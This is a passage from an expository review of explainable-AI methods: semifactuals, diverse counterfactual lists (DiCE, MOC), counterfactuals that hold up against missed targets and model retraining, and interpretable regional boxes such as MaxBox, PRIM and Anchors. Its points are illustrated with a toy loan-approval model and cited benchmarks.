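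The method again gives each feature a turn as the key feature, k. For a query q, it looks for an altered input x′ that meets two objectives:

- maximise |x′_k − q_k|, the change in the key feature
- minimise Σ |x′_i − q_i| over all the other features i

The point x′ must also satisfy two constraints. It must have the same prediction as q, so f(x′) = f(q), and it must be plausible, meaning |log p(x′) − μ| ≤ 1.5σ. Here p is a probability density estimated from the data, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log p over the data.

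Usually no input is best on both objectives, so the method uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the more successful candidates. It runs for 100 generations with a population of 50 and ends with a varied set of candidates, none of which beats another on both objectives.

To choose between them, the method draws a straight line from the query to each candidate, x(t) = (1 − t)q + t·x′, for t from 0 to 1. At ten points along the line, it uses SHAP, a standard technique for dividing a prediction among the features, to estimate each feature's contribution. It then measures the trend in each contribution with Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. The key feature's contribution has to fall, with a tau below −0.3, and the method picks the candidate for which it falls most steadily. The hidden feature is the one whose contribution rises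 most steadily. Finally, the method compares the candidates picked for each key feature and keeps one.

As Mark's loan grows, its size counts less in favour of acceptance, while his unchanged credit score counts for more. Aryal and Keane call this a seesaw pattern. It helps with the problem of direction, because the toy applicant's income contributes less to her refusal as it rises towards 49, but would contribute more if it fell towards 0. The toy lender's score can't produce the other half of the pattern, in which an unchanged feature counts for more, because her savings add 10 points whatever her income is. One feature can count for more as another changes only if the two interact in the model.

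Aryal and Keane found the pattern in 9,175 (89%) of 10,300 of the best semifactuals that eight earlier methods had produced on seven datasets. The share was between 86% and 92% on every dataset. These figures would be more informative if compared with the rate for poor semifactuals, because some of the datasets have 20 or more features, and at least one feature could easily show a rising contribution along almost any path.

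They then compared the new method with the best results from the earlier ones, using 38,223 queries from five datasets. The new method produced the pattern more often on all five datasets, and almost always on four of them, which is unsurprising because it selects for the pattern. It also changed fewer features and stayed more clearly within the query's class on all five, and did better on distance and plausibility on most. The comparison did not include robustness, which Aryal and Keane had measured in 2024.

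A bigger problem is that the explanation gives the hidden feature as the reason for the outcome, even though that feature may hardly matter. Kendall's tau measures how steadily a contribution rises, not how much it rises. For a user study, Aryal and Keane generated an explanation telling a refused applicant that asking for $1,397 instead of $14,318 would not have helped, because she is 57. The method never checks whether the bank would have lent $1,397 to a younger applicant.

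### The candidates that methods throw away

Several of these methods consider many possible semifactuals before returning one:

| Method | Candidates | Output |
|---|---|---|
| KLEOR; Nugent and colleagues | Recorded cases in the query's class | One case |
| PIECE | A series of altered inputs, each with one more feature changed | The last one before the prediction changes |
| Most Distant Neighbour | Recorded cases, with a winner for each feature | The best of the winners |
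| Artelt and Hammer | A separate search for each semifactual | A set, with three in their tests |
| S-GEN | Many possible sets | One set, with one to ten in the main tests |
| Informative Semi-Factuals | A population of 50 for each feature, with a winner for each | The best of the winners, plus a hidden feature |

PIECE and Informative Semi-Factuals both construct many valid semifactuals and discard all but one. Informative Semi-Factuals is the more wasteful. With 20 features, a population of 50 and 100 generations, it goes through about 100,000 candidates to produce one sentence. The Most Distant Neighbour constructs no semifactuals, but it finds one for each feature and returns only the best. Showing people the others would take no further searching.

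Another way to choose among equally distant semifactuals, proposed by Alfano and colleagues, is to let the person rank the features. A job applicant who cares more about a higher salary than about part-time work would learn that the firm would still have hired her at the higher salary.

### What "even if" does to people's beliefs

Psychologists studied semifactuals before most of these methods existed. In *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, McCloy and Byrne (2002) used stories such as that of Philip, who chooses an ice-cream sundae and has an allergic reaction. People judged his choice to be more of a cause, and emotions such as regret to be stronger, when they thought about how things could have turned out differently "if only" he had chosen something else. Thinking that he would have had the reaction "even if" he had chosen something else reduced both judgements. An earlier experiment, in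 *Thinking about What Might Have Been*, found that "even if" thoughts also reduced both judgements compared with imagining no alternative.

Weakening people's belief in a feature's influence makes them better informed if the feature really has none. But it could also make them accept a decision they ought to question. Kenny and Keane say the possible advantages of semifactuals include softening bad news, such as a loan refusal, and making a prediction seem incontestable. Artelt and Hammer describe an "evil" use, in which a semifactual gives people the impression that nothing they do could change the outcome.

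Artelt and Hammer reply that a semifactual can also show people where not to put their effort. This is a good answer when the feature is irrelevant, but a poor one when the semifactual is just short of the boundary, where many of these methods are designed to place it. They suggest adding a counterfactual, which would solve the problem for the toy applicant: "Even if your income were 49, we would refuse, but at 50 we would approve."

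Kenny and Huang focus on favourable decisions, which avoids the danger of persuading people to accept a refusal. Participants in their user study found semifactuals more useful than counterfactuals for such decisions. But someone who relies on a fragile semifactual could lose a loan she already had.

People may also like a semifactual without learning much from it. In *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) generated semifactuals for programs that learn by trial and error. Users rated these semifactuals highly but understood the program no better than users who saw semifactuals from a baseline method. This suggests that high ratings are a poor guide to how much people have learned. It doesn't show that semifactuals teach people nothing, because both groups saw them.

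## What does one point leave out, and do several points supply it?

The toy applicant, with an income of 40 and savings of 5, needs a score of 60. She could reach it with an income of 50, with savings of 10, or with an income of 42 and savings of 9. A lender that mentions only the first option tells her the truth, but she may have no way to raise her income, may reach only 49, or may reach 50 after the lender has switched to a new model.

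### Different methods, different answers

Different methods often return different counterfactuals for the same prediction. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, ran ten methods on 40 datasets. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset, then explained 200 of each model's predictions. With two other kinds of explanation included, they produced 192,000 explanations.

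One of their examples is a 26-year-old widow in a census dataset who, a model predicts, earns less than $50,000 a year. Nine of the ten methods found a counterfactual for her. Two versions of NICE changed only her capital gains, from $0 to $8,614. DiCE raised them to $28,533 and also changed her age to 50. Four other methods changed her race, and the remaining two changed her sex. One of those last two counterfactuals is a 39-year-old man who has never married and whose household role is "wife".

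A lender whose model relied on race could hide this just by choosing DiCE or the right version of NICE. Brughmans and colleagues measured how much freedom such a choice gives by counting the features that at least one method left unchanged, which on average were 99.6% of all features. Almost any ten methods would score highly on this measure, because it excludes a feature only if every method changes it.

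The share of features that at least one method changed is more informative. It was 62% for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks. For the four methods designed only to stay close to the query or change few features, it was 37% and 36%. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the methods' different criteria for a good counterfactual. But methods with similar aims can also disagree. DiCE and SEDC are both among these four, yet with the random forests, SEDC did not change 71% of the features that DiCE changed.

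The explanations are still true, since, as Brughmans and colleagues point out, a valid counterfactual changes the prediction whatever other methods return. They take the disagreement as a sign that one explanation can't capture the whole decision. How much this matters depends on who chooses the explanation. A doctor usually wants the same thing as the patient and so has little reason to pick a misleading one, but a bank may have a reason to, because its interests oppose those of a customer it has turned down.

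Brughmans and colleagues consider three remedies. Showing people every counterfactual could overwhelm them and reveal too much about the model. Combining the counterfactuals into one explanation might only move the disagreement to the methods that combine them. The researchers prefer to make each company document how it arrived at an explanation, so that a third party can check whether it considered the customer's interests. This could catch a lender that was hiding its use of race. It would help the toy applicant less, because her lender has nothing to hide but doesn't know which valid answer would suit her.

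### What the lender has to assume

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that a counterfactual is useful as advice only if several unstated assumptions hold. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. In the paper's example, a lender considers income and length of employment, and tells a man to increase his income. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment falls, and the lender may still refuse him. If he waits for a raise, his length of employment grows in the meantime, so a smaller increase than the lender specified could be enough.

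Another assumption is that the spread of the data shows how hard each change would be. On that basis, one lender might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and another with $10,000, but neither figure would reflect how hard the changes would be for the applicant. More data about other customers wouldn't solve this, because a change that is easy for one person can be very hard for another.

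People also have goals other than getting the loan. Someone who is about to change jobs for better health insurance probably won't stay just because a lender values long employment. But if the explanation covers only income and debt, he may change jobs without knowing that length of employment matters. Loans can also be approved on different terms. A counterfactual that leads to a high-interest loan may not help someone who would only accept a low rate, and the lender decides which rate to explain.

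Some methods try to account for what is possible. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines hard constraints from subject experts with soft constraints that an algorithm infers from dependencies in the data. Its hard constraints for a census dataset include that nobody can get younger, and that anyone who reaches a higher level of education must also get older. These rules exclude some absurd suggestions, but the second doesn't specify how much older, so somebody who left school early and gained a doctorate a year later would satisfy it. Rules derived from other people's records also can't show whether a particular applicant has, for example, a sick parent to look after.

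The lender could ask the applicant about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because the lender would need this information to respect her autonomy, but collecting it would intrude on her autonomy.

One could also reply that a counterfactual doesn't have to be advice. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, a paper about the software package of that name, write that counterfactuals that ignore causes are generally unsuitable for recourse but can still show which features affect a prediction and help to reveal a biased model. This is a good defence of the single point as a description of the model, but not as a guide to recourse, which is the use that matters most to someone who has been refused a loan.

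### Missing the target

Suppose the lender tells the toy applicant that an income of 42 and savings of 9 would be enough. She raises her income to 42 but her savings only to 8.5. Her score is 42 + 17 = 59, and the lender refuses her again, although she has gained nine of the ten points she needed.

Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, calculate how often this kind of thing would happen if people missed their targets by random amounts. For a linear model with normally distributed errors, the probability of failure is:

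1 − Φ(m / (σ · ‖w‖))

Here m is how far the recommended point's score lies past the boundary, σ is the standard deviation of the error in each feature, and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the point lies on the boundary, m is zero and the probability of failure is 50%, however small the errors are.

The toy lender's weights are 1 and 2, so ‖w‖ is √5, or about 2.24. If the errors in income and savings each have a standard deviation of 1 thousand, an applicant who aims for an income of 50 with savings of 5 will fail half the time. To fail only 10% of the time, she needs a margin of 1.28 × 2.24, or about 2.9 points, so the lender should tell her to aim for an income of 52.9.

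Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression and a neural network on each of three datasets, which covered income, credit and criminal reoffending. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and added errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues failed between 43% and 50% of the time. Pawelczyk and colleagues' own method, PROBE, lets people choose an acceptable failure rate. With the limit set at 35%, its counterfactuals failed between 24% and 35% of the time, but the total changes they required were 1.2 to 4.8 times as large as those from the older method.

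More cautious methods require even larger changes. One of them, ROAR, almost never failed with the logistic regressions, but its changes were two to five times as large as PROBE's. With the neural network for the credit data, it found a working counterfactual for only 6% of people.

These failure rates probably exaggerate the problem for people who understand what they have been told. The simulated errors are large, at a tenth of each feature's range, and are as likely to help as to hurt. A real applicant who hears "an income of 50" will probably treat it as a minimum and try not to stop at 49.5. But this is only safe if more is always better. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people who have been in their jobs for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more. Someone who aimed for four years and stayed for five would lose the loan.

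A lender could leave room for error by describing a region, or by recommending a single point farther inside the approved area, as PROBE does. With the farther point, the applicant has to do more, and may do more than she needed to.

### When the lender changes its model

Lenders regularly retrain their models on new data, which can move the decision boundary while a customer is still working towards it. Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how often a counterfactual for one model would still work for its replacements. One of their datasets, HELOC, contains 10,459 credit records with 23 features. They trained 30 replacement models on the original training data plus a random sample of other records, and another 30 on samples of the other records alone.

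Kostrzewa and colleagues first tried PPCEF, a method that looks for close and plausible counterfactuals but doesn't prepare for retraining. More than 99% of its counterfactuals worked for the original models. This table shows how many still worked, on average, for the replacement models, alongside the results for the group's own method, CROCE.

| Model and method | Original data plus new sample | New sample only | Distance from query |
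|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, PPCEF | 80% | 65% | 1.8 |
| Neural network, CROCE | 98% | 93% | 2.2 |
| Logistic regression, PPCEF | 42% | 42% | 1.8 |
| Logistic regression, CROCE | 100% | 99.9% | 3.4 |

CROCE trains 40 models on resampled data and searches for a close, plausible point in an area where they tend to agree on the wanted prediction. The table gives its results when the required average probability is 70%. Much better protection against retraining increased the distance by about a fifth with the neural network and nearly doubled it with the logistic regression.

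PPCEF's 42% is surprisingly low, because if retraining moved the boundary slightly in a random direction, even a point on the original boundary should remain valid about half the time. The replacement logistic regressions may have differed systematically from the original. The default version of RobX, a method designed to withstand retraining, reached only 43%.

All the replacement models learned from the same kind of customers as the original. In a recession, the customers would change, and CROCE's protection might not hold. Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on the 40 models covering the changes that occur.

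According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the customer makes the recommended changes, the lender would have to approve the loan even if its new model would refuse it. This would spare the customer the larger changes that CROCE requires and make the lender bear the risk of changing its model. The rule would work with a single point, and a promise about one point would be easier to keep than a promise about many.

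### DiCE: a list chosen for variety

The best-known method for producing a list is DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. It chooses k counterfactuals together, c₁ to cₖ, by minimising a loss with three parts. In the form given by *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023), the loss is:

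(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The first two parts are much the same as Wachter and colleagues' loss, but averaged over the list. Here y is the desired prediction and x is the query. The third part is new and rewards a list whose members differ from one another.

To measure diversity, DiCE puts the similarity between every pair of counterfactuals into a table, K, and calculates its determinant. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025), which reuses this idea, defines the similarity of two counterfactuals as 1/(1 + the distance between them). Two identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1, and the similarity approaches 0 as they move apart. With two counterfactuals whose similarity is s, the table and its determinant are:

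K = [1, s; s, 1], det(K) = 1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

Suppose the toy lender wants to offer two counterfactuals and measures distance as before, dividing changes in income by 10 and changes in savings by 2. The first option is an income of 50 with savings of 5, and the second is an income of 40 with savings of 10. They are 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 apart, so their similarity is 1/4.5, or 0.22, and the determinant is 0.95. If the lender replaces the second option with an income of 49 and savings of 5.5, the distance is only 0.35, the similarity is 0.74 and the determinant is 0.45. The determinant is 0 for any list that contains the same option twice.

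The list still depends on the weights. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) gives DiCE's default weights as 0.5 for closeness and 1 for diversity. All the options here get the loan, so we can ignore the first part of the loss. The varied pair has an average distance of 1.75 from the applicant, and its loss is 0.5 × 1.75 − 0.95 = −0.08. The similar pair has an average distance of 1.075 and a loss of 0.09, so DiCE would return the varied pair. If the lender cut the weight on diversity to 0.5, the loss would be 0.40 for the varied pair and 0.31 for the similar pair. DiCE would then return the similar pair, and the applicant would receive two options that both amount to earning about ten thousand more.

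DiCE also doesn't guarantee that every counterfactual it lists will change the model's prediction. In the same 2020 paper's tests, at least 96% of its counterfactuals were valid on three datasets, but on a hospital triage dataset the figure ranged from 68% to 99% across five settings.

### MOC: keeping every defensible compromise

The multi-objective counterfactuals method (MOC), which Dandl and colleagues include in their package, tries to minimise four things at once without weighting them: the gap between the prediction and the wanted range, the distance from the query, the number of features changed, and the distance from the nearest training data. One counterfactual dominates another if it is at least as good on all four and better on at least one. MOC returns every counterfactual it has found that no other dominates, which is called a Pareto set.

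Suppose only one of the toy lender's past customers had figures close to those it might recommend, and that customer had an income of 42 and savings of 9. The table shows four inputs that would get the loan, with distances scaled as before.

| Income and savings | Distance from applicant | Features changed | Distance from past customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 42 and 9 | 2.2 | 2 | 0 |
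| 40 and 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 41 and 10 | 2.6 | 2 | 0.6 |

The last option drops out because an income of 42 with savings of 9 does better on both distances and at least as well on the number of changes. Each of the remaining three beats every other option on at least one measure, so all three are in the Pareto set. The applicant can decide whether she cares more about a small change or about following a path that a real customer has taken.

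MOC finds its candidates with a genetic algorithm that resets some features to their original values to limit the number of changes. It then returns the undominated candidates from all generations, not just the last.

Even without weights, the lender has to choose a measure of distance. If it used straight-line distance without scaling, savings of 10 would be closer to both the applicant and the past customer than an income of 50 would. Since both options change one feature, the income of 50 would then be dominated and disappear from the list.

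Dandl and colleagues demonstrate MOC on a bank customer who wants to borrow 12,680. A random forest trained on seven features gives the customer a 38% probability of being a good credit risk, and they ask what would raise this to at least 60%. MOC returns 53 counterfactuals, but only 22 of them reach 60%. Getting close to the wanted prediction is only one of MOC's four goals, so a counterfactual that misses 60% can be kept because it does well on another. The package has a function for removing the ones that miss.

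All 22 remaining counterfactuals reduce the loan amount, and all but one change nothing else except, in some cases, the length of the loan. The first three on the full list change only the amount, to 7,460, 7,054 and 6,435. Mathematically, they are three separate compromises, but the customer would probably see them as one piece of advice.

In a benchmark on six datasets, Dandl and colleagues compared MOC with two other methods, which they had extended to return several counterfactuals. MOC's counterfactuals changed fewer features and stayed closer to the query than those of its main rival, NICE, but NICE's were closer to the training data. MOC did slightly better on these goals combined. They also treated finding more undominated counterfactuals as a better result, which makes sense for a search algorithm, but someone who has to read the list may well not find a longer one better.

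### What a list can and can't fix

A list is most useful when the lender doesn't know what its customer can do. Dandl and colleagues argue that a set is more likely than a single point to contain something that fits a person's preferences, including preferences that weren't given to the method. Barocas and colleagues likewise see diverse lists, along with interactive tools for trying out changes, as a way for customers to use what they know about their own lives. The toy applicant might know that she can save another 5 thousand but won't get a raise, and the lender doesn't need to ask why.

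Like a single point, each item on the list assumes that her other features stay the same. The items can also change different features but require the same action. Staying in the same job, for example, might bring both a higher income and a longer career.

A list of options does little to protect an applicant against missed targets or retraining. The toy lender's three options (an income of 50, savings of 10, or an income of 42 with savings of 9) all lie exactly on the boundary. Whichever she chooses, she will fail half the time if her errors are random. If the lender raises the required score from 60 to 61, all three options stop working. She would be better off with a single option with a margin of two or three points.

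Longer lists also reveal more about the model. Barocas and colleagues warn that enough counterfactuals could allow someone to reconstruct it, which companies will want to prevent. Two would be enough for the toy lender. Anyone who knew that it added up weighted income and savings could work out the ratio of the weights from "an income of 50" and "savings of 10", because both lie on the boundary. Giving each customer only one boundary point wouldn't keep the model secret either, because two customers could combine their points to find the same boundary.

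A set of counterfactuals only helps people who understand it, so *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) uses language models to explain such sets, for example five counterfactuals from DiCE for one person in a census dataset. A summary could replace MOC's 22 suggestions with "borrow no more than 7,460". That would go beyond the list, which shows that the random forest accepts 7,460, 7,054 and 6,435 but not whether it would accept 7,200.

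Mothilal and colleagues found that DiCE's lists could approximate the decision boundary near the query well, so a list can be a reasonable basis for guessing what happens between its members. But such a guess can be wrong. Suppose a second lender approves anyone with an income of at least 50 or savings of at least 10. It could offer the applicant the same two options as the toy lender. If she made half of each change, reaching an income of 45 and savings of 7.5, the toy lender would approve her on a score of 60, but the second lender would refuse her. From the two options alone, she would have to make the same guess about both lenders, so she would be wrong about one of them.

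## How is a region found in which the prediction stays the same?

With only a list of options, the toy applicant has to guess what happens between them. A lender could instead describe a whole region: "We refuse everyone whose income is below 45 and whose savings are below 7.5." Her income of 40 and savings of 5 put her inside it. This factual explanation also gives her many semifactuals, because she would still have been refused with any other input in the region.

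The Explanation Sets framework of Fernández and colleagues defines both semifactuals and counterfactuals as sets. It starts from a neighbourhood, meaning the inputs that may serve as explanations. A person can restrict this neighbourhood, so the applicant could exclude every input in which her income falls. If most inputs in the neighbourhood have predictions similar to the query's, they form a set of semifactuals, and if most have dissimilar predictions, they form a set of counterfactuals.

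The same definition covers regression, in which a model predicts a number. Suppose a model values a flat at €300,000 and the seller regards any valuation within €15,000 of that as much the same. A permitted change that keeps the valuation between €285,000 and €315,000 gives a semifactual, and one that moves it outside that range gives a counterfactual. Someone has to choose the €15,000 margin, and a smaller one would turn some semifactuals into counterfactuals.

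The framework does not specify how to find a set or how to describe it to someone. The toy lender refuses all inputs below a slanted line, an area that is easy to describe only because the rule is so simple. For models with many features and irregular boundaries, most methods look only for a box, which is a range of values for each feature.

### The largest box around the query

In *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023) look for the largest box that contains the query and in which every prediction stays within a chosen range, Y′. They call this box an interpretable regional descriptor (IRD). For a classifier, Y′ is a range of probabilities. For example, a bank might treat any predicted chance of default between 30% and 60% as a moderate risk. For a regression, Y′ extends some distance above and below the query's prediction.

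Three measures define the task for a box B, a query q and a model f:

- coverage(B) = P(x ∈ B), the share of all inputs that fall in the box
- precision(B) = P(f(x) ∈ Y′ | x ∈ B), the share of inputs in the box whose predictions are in the range
- locality(B) = 1 if q ∈ B, and 0 otherwise

The best box has the highest coverage among those whose precision and locality are both 1. In practice, a program estimates coverage and precision by counting data points.

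Suppose the toy lender's applicants have incomes from 0 to 100 and savings from 0 to 20, with every combination equally common. This table compares four boxes.

| Box | Coverage | Precision | Contains the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 50, savings below 10 | 25% | 95% | Yes |
| Income below 30, savings below 15 | 22.5% | 100% | No |
| Income up to 40, savings below 10 | 20% | 100% | Yes |
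| Income below 45, savings below 7.5 | 16.9% | 100% | Yes |

The first box fails because it contains inputs that the lender approves, such as an income of 49 with savings of 9, which scores 67. The second is the largest perfectly precise box anywhere, but it doesn't explain this applicant's refusal because her income is too high to fall inside it. The third is therefore her IRD. It covers only half of the inputs the lender refuses because a box can't follow a slanted boundary.

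The third box is also a rather poor explanation for her. Her income of 40 lies at its upper edge, so the box contains no input in which she earns more. The fourth box is smaller but leaves room for both her income and her savings to rise. Under the definition of an IRD, the third box still ranks above the fourth because it is larger, and the position of the query within the box is not considered.

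Which box is largest also depends on how coverage is measured. If the lender counted its actual customers in each box, the fourth box would be the largest whenever more customers had incomes between 40 and 45 with savings below 7.5 than had incomes up to 40 with savings between 7.5 and 10. The explanation would then depend partly on who the other customers are, as with the distance measure in a nearest-point method.

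### One feature at a time, or all together

The first box in the table combines two ranges that are each correct on their own. With savings of 5, the lender refuses the applicant at any income below 50. With an income of 40, it refuses her at any savings below 10. Someone who heard both statements could easily conclude that the lender would refuse her with an income of 49 and savings of 9.

The gap between single-feature ranges and joint ranges can be much wider in a realistic model. In Dandl and colleagues' main example, a woman of 22 asks a bank for a loan of €4,000 over 30 months to buy a car. She has a skilled job, a rented home, little in her savings account and a moderate balance in her checking account. A model predicts a moderate risk, and the bank refuses the loan.

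If only one of the nine features changes, the prediction stays the same at any age from 19 to 75, the full range in the data, and for any kind of housing or level of job. It also stays the same for any loan amount from €2,127 to €8,424 or any loan length from 6 to 44 months.

If all the features may change together, the ranges shrink. She must be between 19 and 22, rent her home, and have a skilled or highly skilled job. The loan must be between €4,000 and €5,389 and last between 26 and 33 months. This range for the loan amount is less than a quarter as wide as the one found when only the amount changes. Only four features have the same range either way. Her sex, her savings and the loan's purpose can take any value in the data, and her checking account can hold little or a moderate amount.

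Like the toy applicant, this customer lies at the edge of her box: its loan range starts at exactly the €4,000 she asked for. The single-feature range shows that she could ask for as little as €2,127, with everything else unchanged, and still be a moderate risk. From the box alone, she might wrongly think that asking for slightly less than €4,000 would change the prediction.

Both kinds of range are correct, but single-feature ranges apply only when one feature changes, so someone who may change several needs the joint ranges. Dandl and colleagues prove that no valid box can extend beyond the single-feature ranges. In the toy case, a box that reached an income of 50 would have to include an income of 50 with savings of 5. The lender approves that combination, so the box would not be valid.

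A person can also ask for some features to stay fixed. If the toy applicant fixes her savings at 5, her box becomes "any income below 50", which is much more useful to her if she is only considering a raise. Fixing features also helps with long explanations. A box has a range for every feature, so with fifty features it may be nearly as hard to read as the model.

From the joint box, the bank can derive many "even if" sentences, such as "Even if you had moderate savings and were highly skilled, you would still be a moderate risk." It can also derive sentences about unfavourable changes, such as "Even if you had little in your checking account, you would still not become a high risk," which Dandl and colleagues call a safety bound. The box doesn't specify which changes ought to lower the risk, so readers need to know enough about lending to recognise which sentences support the refusal.

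### What a range reveals about a feature

The ranges of a maximal box can also show that the model uses a feature. A box is maximal if extending it along any feature would bring in a prediction outside Y′. Dandl and colleagues prove that a feature the model ignores has its full range in every maximal box, so the model must use any feature whose range is narrower.

They also prove that if changing a feature alone could move the query's prediction outside Y′, that feature cannot have its full range in a box with a precision of 1. In the credit example, savings and purpose have their full ranges, so changing either one alone would not have altered the prediction.

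But a narrow range does not mean that changing the feature would change the prediction. The woman's box allows only rented housing, yet buying a home alone would not have changed her prediction, because housing matters only in combination with other changes. The width of a range is therefore a poor measure of a feature's importance. In the toy case, all boxes from "income up to 40, savings below 10" to "income below 50, savings up to 5" can be maximal, and they give the two features quite different ranges.

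The theorems can help check a model for discrimination. If a maximal box for a female customer excluded men, the model would have to be using sex. Dandl and colleagues caution that a box containing both sexes doesn't show that the model is fair. The model may treat men and women differently outside the box. It could even do so inside. A predicted 35% chance of default for a woman and 55% for an otherwise identical man could both fall in the box, because both count as moderate.

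### Shrinking a box and growing one

Finding the largest box exactly is computationally hard, so programs work with a limited number of data points and adjust the edges step by step. Some shrink a box that starts too big, and others grow a box outwards from the query. Dandl and colleagues adapted three existing methods to the task.

MaxBox starts with the box formed by the single-feature ranges and shrinks it. It picks a data point inside the box that has a different prediction and tries every cut that excludes that point. In the toy case, the starting box is "income below 50, savings below 10". If it contains one approved customer, with an income of 49 and savings of 9, MaxBox can lower the limit on income to 49 or the limit on savings to 9. If a cut leaves other points with a different prediction inside, MaxBox cuts again. It drops any box that can no longer improve on the best one found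 so far, and returns the valid box that contains the most data points.

If the customer with an income of 49 and savings of 9 were the only approved one in the starting box, MaxBox would stop after a single cut. Either box that this cut could produce would contain an income of 48 with savings of 8, which scores 64. The explanation would therefore be false, even though the box would have a precision of 1 on the lender's data.

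PRIM, short for Patient Rule Induction Method, also shrinks the box but removes thin slices, each holding about 5% of the data points. At each step it removes the slice whose removal raises precision most, and it continues until no wrong predictions are left in the box. It then adds slices back if they bring in no wrong predictions. When several slices are equally good, it picks one at random, so two runs can produce different boxes for the same customer.

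*MAIRE* (2020) introduced a method that grows the box from the query. Coverage and precision change in jumps as an edge passes each data point, so they have no useful gradient. MAIRE replaces them with smooth approximations and moves the edges in the direction that increases these, much as a training algorithm adjusts a neural network. Dandl and colleagues' version returns the largest box it has found that contains no wrong predictions.

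All three methods can miss exceptions where there are no data. Dandl and colleagues therefore add a post-processing step that generates new inputs inside the box and gets the model's predictions for them. If some predictions are wrong, the program removes the slices with the lowest precision for their size. It then tests slices just outside the box, using 100 new inputs for each, and adds the largest one in which every prediction is right. The slices start at a tenth of a feature's range and become thinner when none can be added. In the MaxBox example, this step would probably find the approvals around an income of 48 and savings of 8 and shrink the box further.

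### What the benchmark found

Dandl and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets with 315 to 1,473 records and 7 to 18 features. For each dataset, they explained five inputs and used four types of model: a linear or logistic one, a neural network, a random forest, and a model derived from a decision tree that predicts whether an input falls in the same box as the query. Their baseline was Anchors, an older rule-finding method, set to look for a precision of 1 with each numeric feature divided into 20 bins.

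Before post-processing, MaxBox had the highest precision on both the training data and newly generated inputs. PRIM had the highest average coverage, but its boxes included new inputs with the wrong predictions. The table shows how often the boxes were maximal when tested on new inputs, and how many times each method called the model, before and after post-processing.

| Method | Maximal before | Maximal after | Calls before | Calls after |
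|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxBox | 6% | 41% | 184 | 55,769 |
| PRIM | 18% | 39% | 184 | 46,070 |
| MAIRE | 4% | 41% | 184 | 68,126 |
| Anchors | 16% | 40% | 26,402 | 94,448 |

MaxBox's figure was only 6%, although 60% of the same boxes were maximal when tested on the training data. Even after post-processing, most boxes could have been larger. This weakens the inference from narrow ranges, which holds only for maximal boxes. A box that is not maximal may exclude men only because it stopped growing too early.

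Post-processing also improved coverage and precision on average and made the methods' results more alike. It required about 57,000 extra calls to the model per box, averaged over all the methods and both ways of supplying data. At a millisecond per prediction, these calls take about a minute, but they could be slow with a large model or expensive if the provider charges for each query. The random sampling made the boxes less consistent from one run to the next.

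An improvement that took less computation was to replace the training data with new inputs spread evenly over the starting box. This raised the number of calls to about 1,600, and coverage and precision on new inputs were slightly higher.

Dandl and colleagues conclude that all three methods beat Anchors on coverage, precision and number of calls. The difference in calls is obvious, but the evidence on coverage is weaker. They made 36 statistical comparisons and so required a p-value below about 0.0014. The p-value for MaxBox against Anchors on coverage was 0.62 on the training data and 0.04 on new inputs. MaxBox's advantage in precision met the threshold on both, but PRIM's and MAIRE's did not meet it on new inputs.

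### Anchors: fixing some features and freeing the rest

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method that needs only black-box access. An anchor is a rule meant to keep the prediction the same however the features it doesn't mention change. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the output as the rule with the highest coverage among those that apply to the query and have a precision of at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is included because the method estimates precision from samples, and the estimate may be wrong by chance.

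By default τ is 0.95, so an anchor may be wrong for one input in twenty. The toy lender's false box, "income below 50, savings below 10", has a precision of exactly 95%, so it would pass. Anchors couldn't find it, though, because the method either leaves a feature free or fixes it at the query's value, rather than moving the edges of a range.

For the toy applicant, fixing savings at 5 and letting income vary gives a precision of 50%, since the lender approves every income from 50 to 100. Fixing income at 40 and letting savings vary also gives 50%. The only acceptable rule is then "income 40 and savings 5", which applies to nobody else.

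Dividing the features into bins beforehand helps a little. With ten equal bins for each feature, the rule becomes "income from 40 to 50 and savings from 4 to 6". Its precision is again 95%, and its coverage is 1%, compared with 20% for the largest valid box. Wider bins would cover more people but include more approvals, and Anchors can't adjust the bins during its search.

The default Anchors program may not maximise coverage. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of Anchors for text, explains that coverage can take a lot of computation to calculate, so the program looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough. A rule with fewer conditions usually covers more inputs, but this is not guaranteed.

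A rule from Anchors such as "You were refused because you have no job" is much easier to take in than nine ranges, and when a few features settle the outcome, a rule about those features is the natural explanation. One can also combine many such rules to explain a whole model. In tests on three datasets, *MAIRE* reached its maximum coverage with fewer rules than a collection of anchors did.

### Rules read off trees

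LORE, which produced Guidotti and colleagues' rule about the unemployed 22-year-old, uses a genetic algorithm to generate inputs around the query. It labels these inputs with the model's predictions and trains a small decision tree on them. The conditions along the query's path through the tree form the factual rule.

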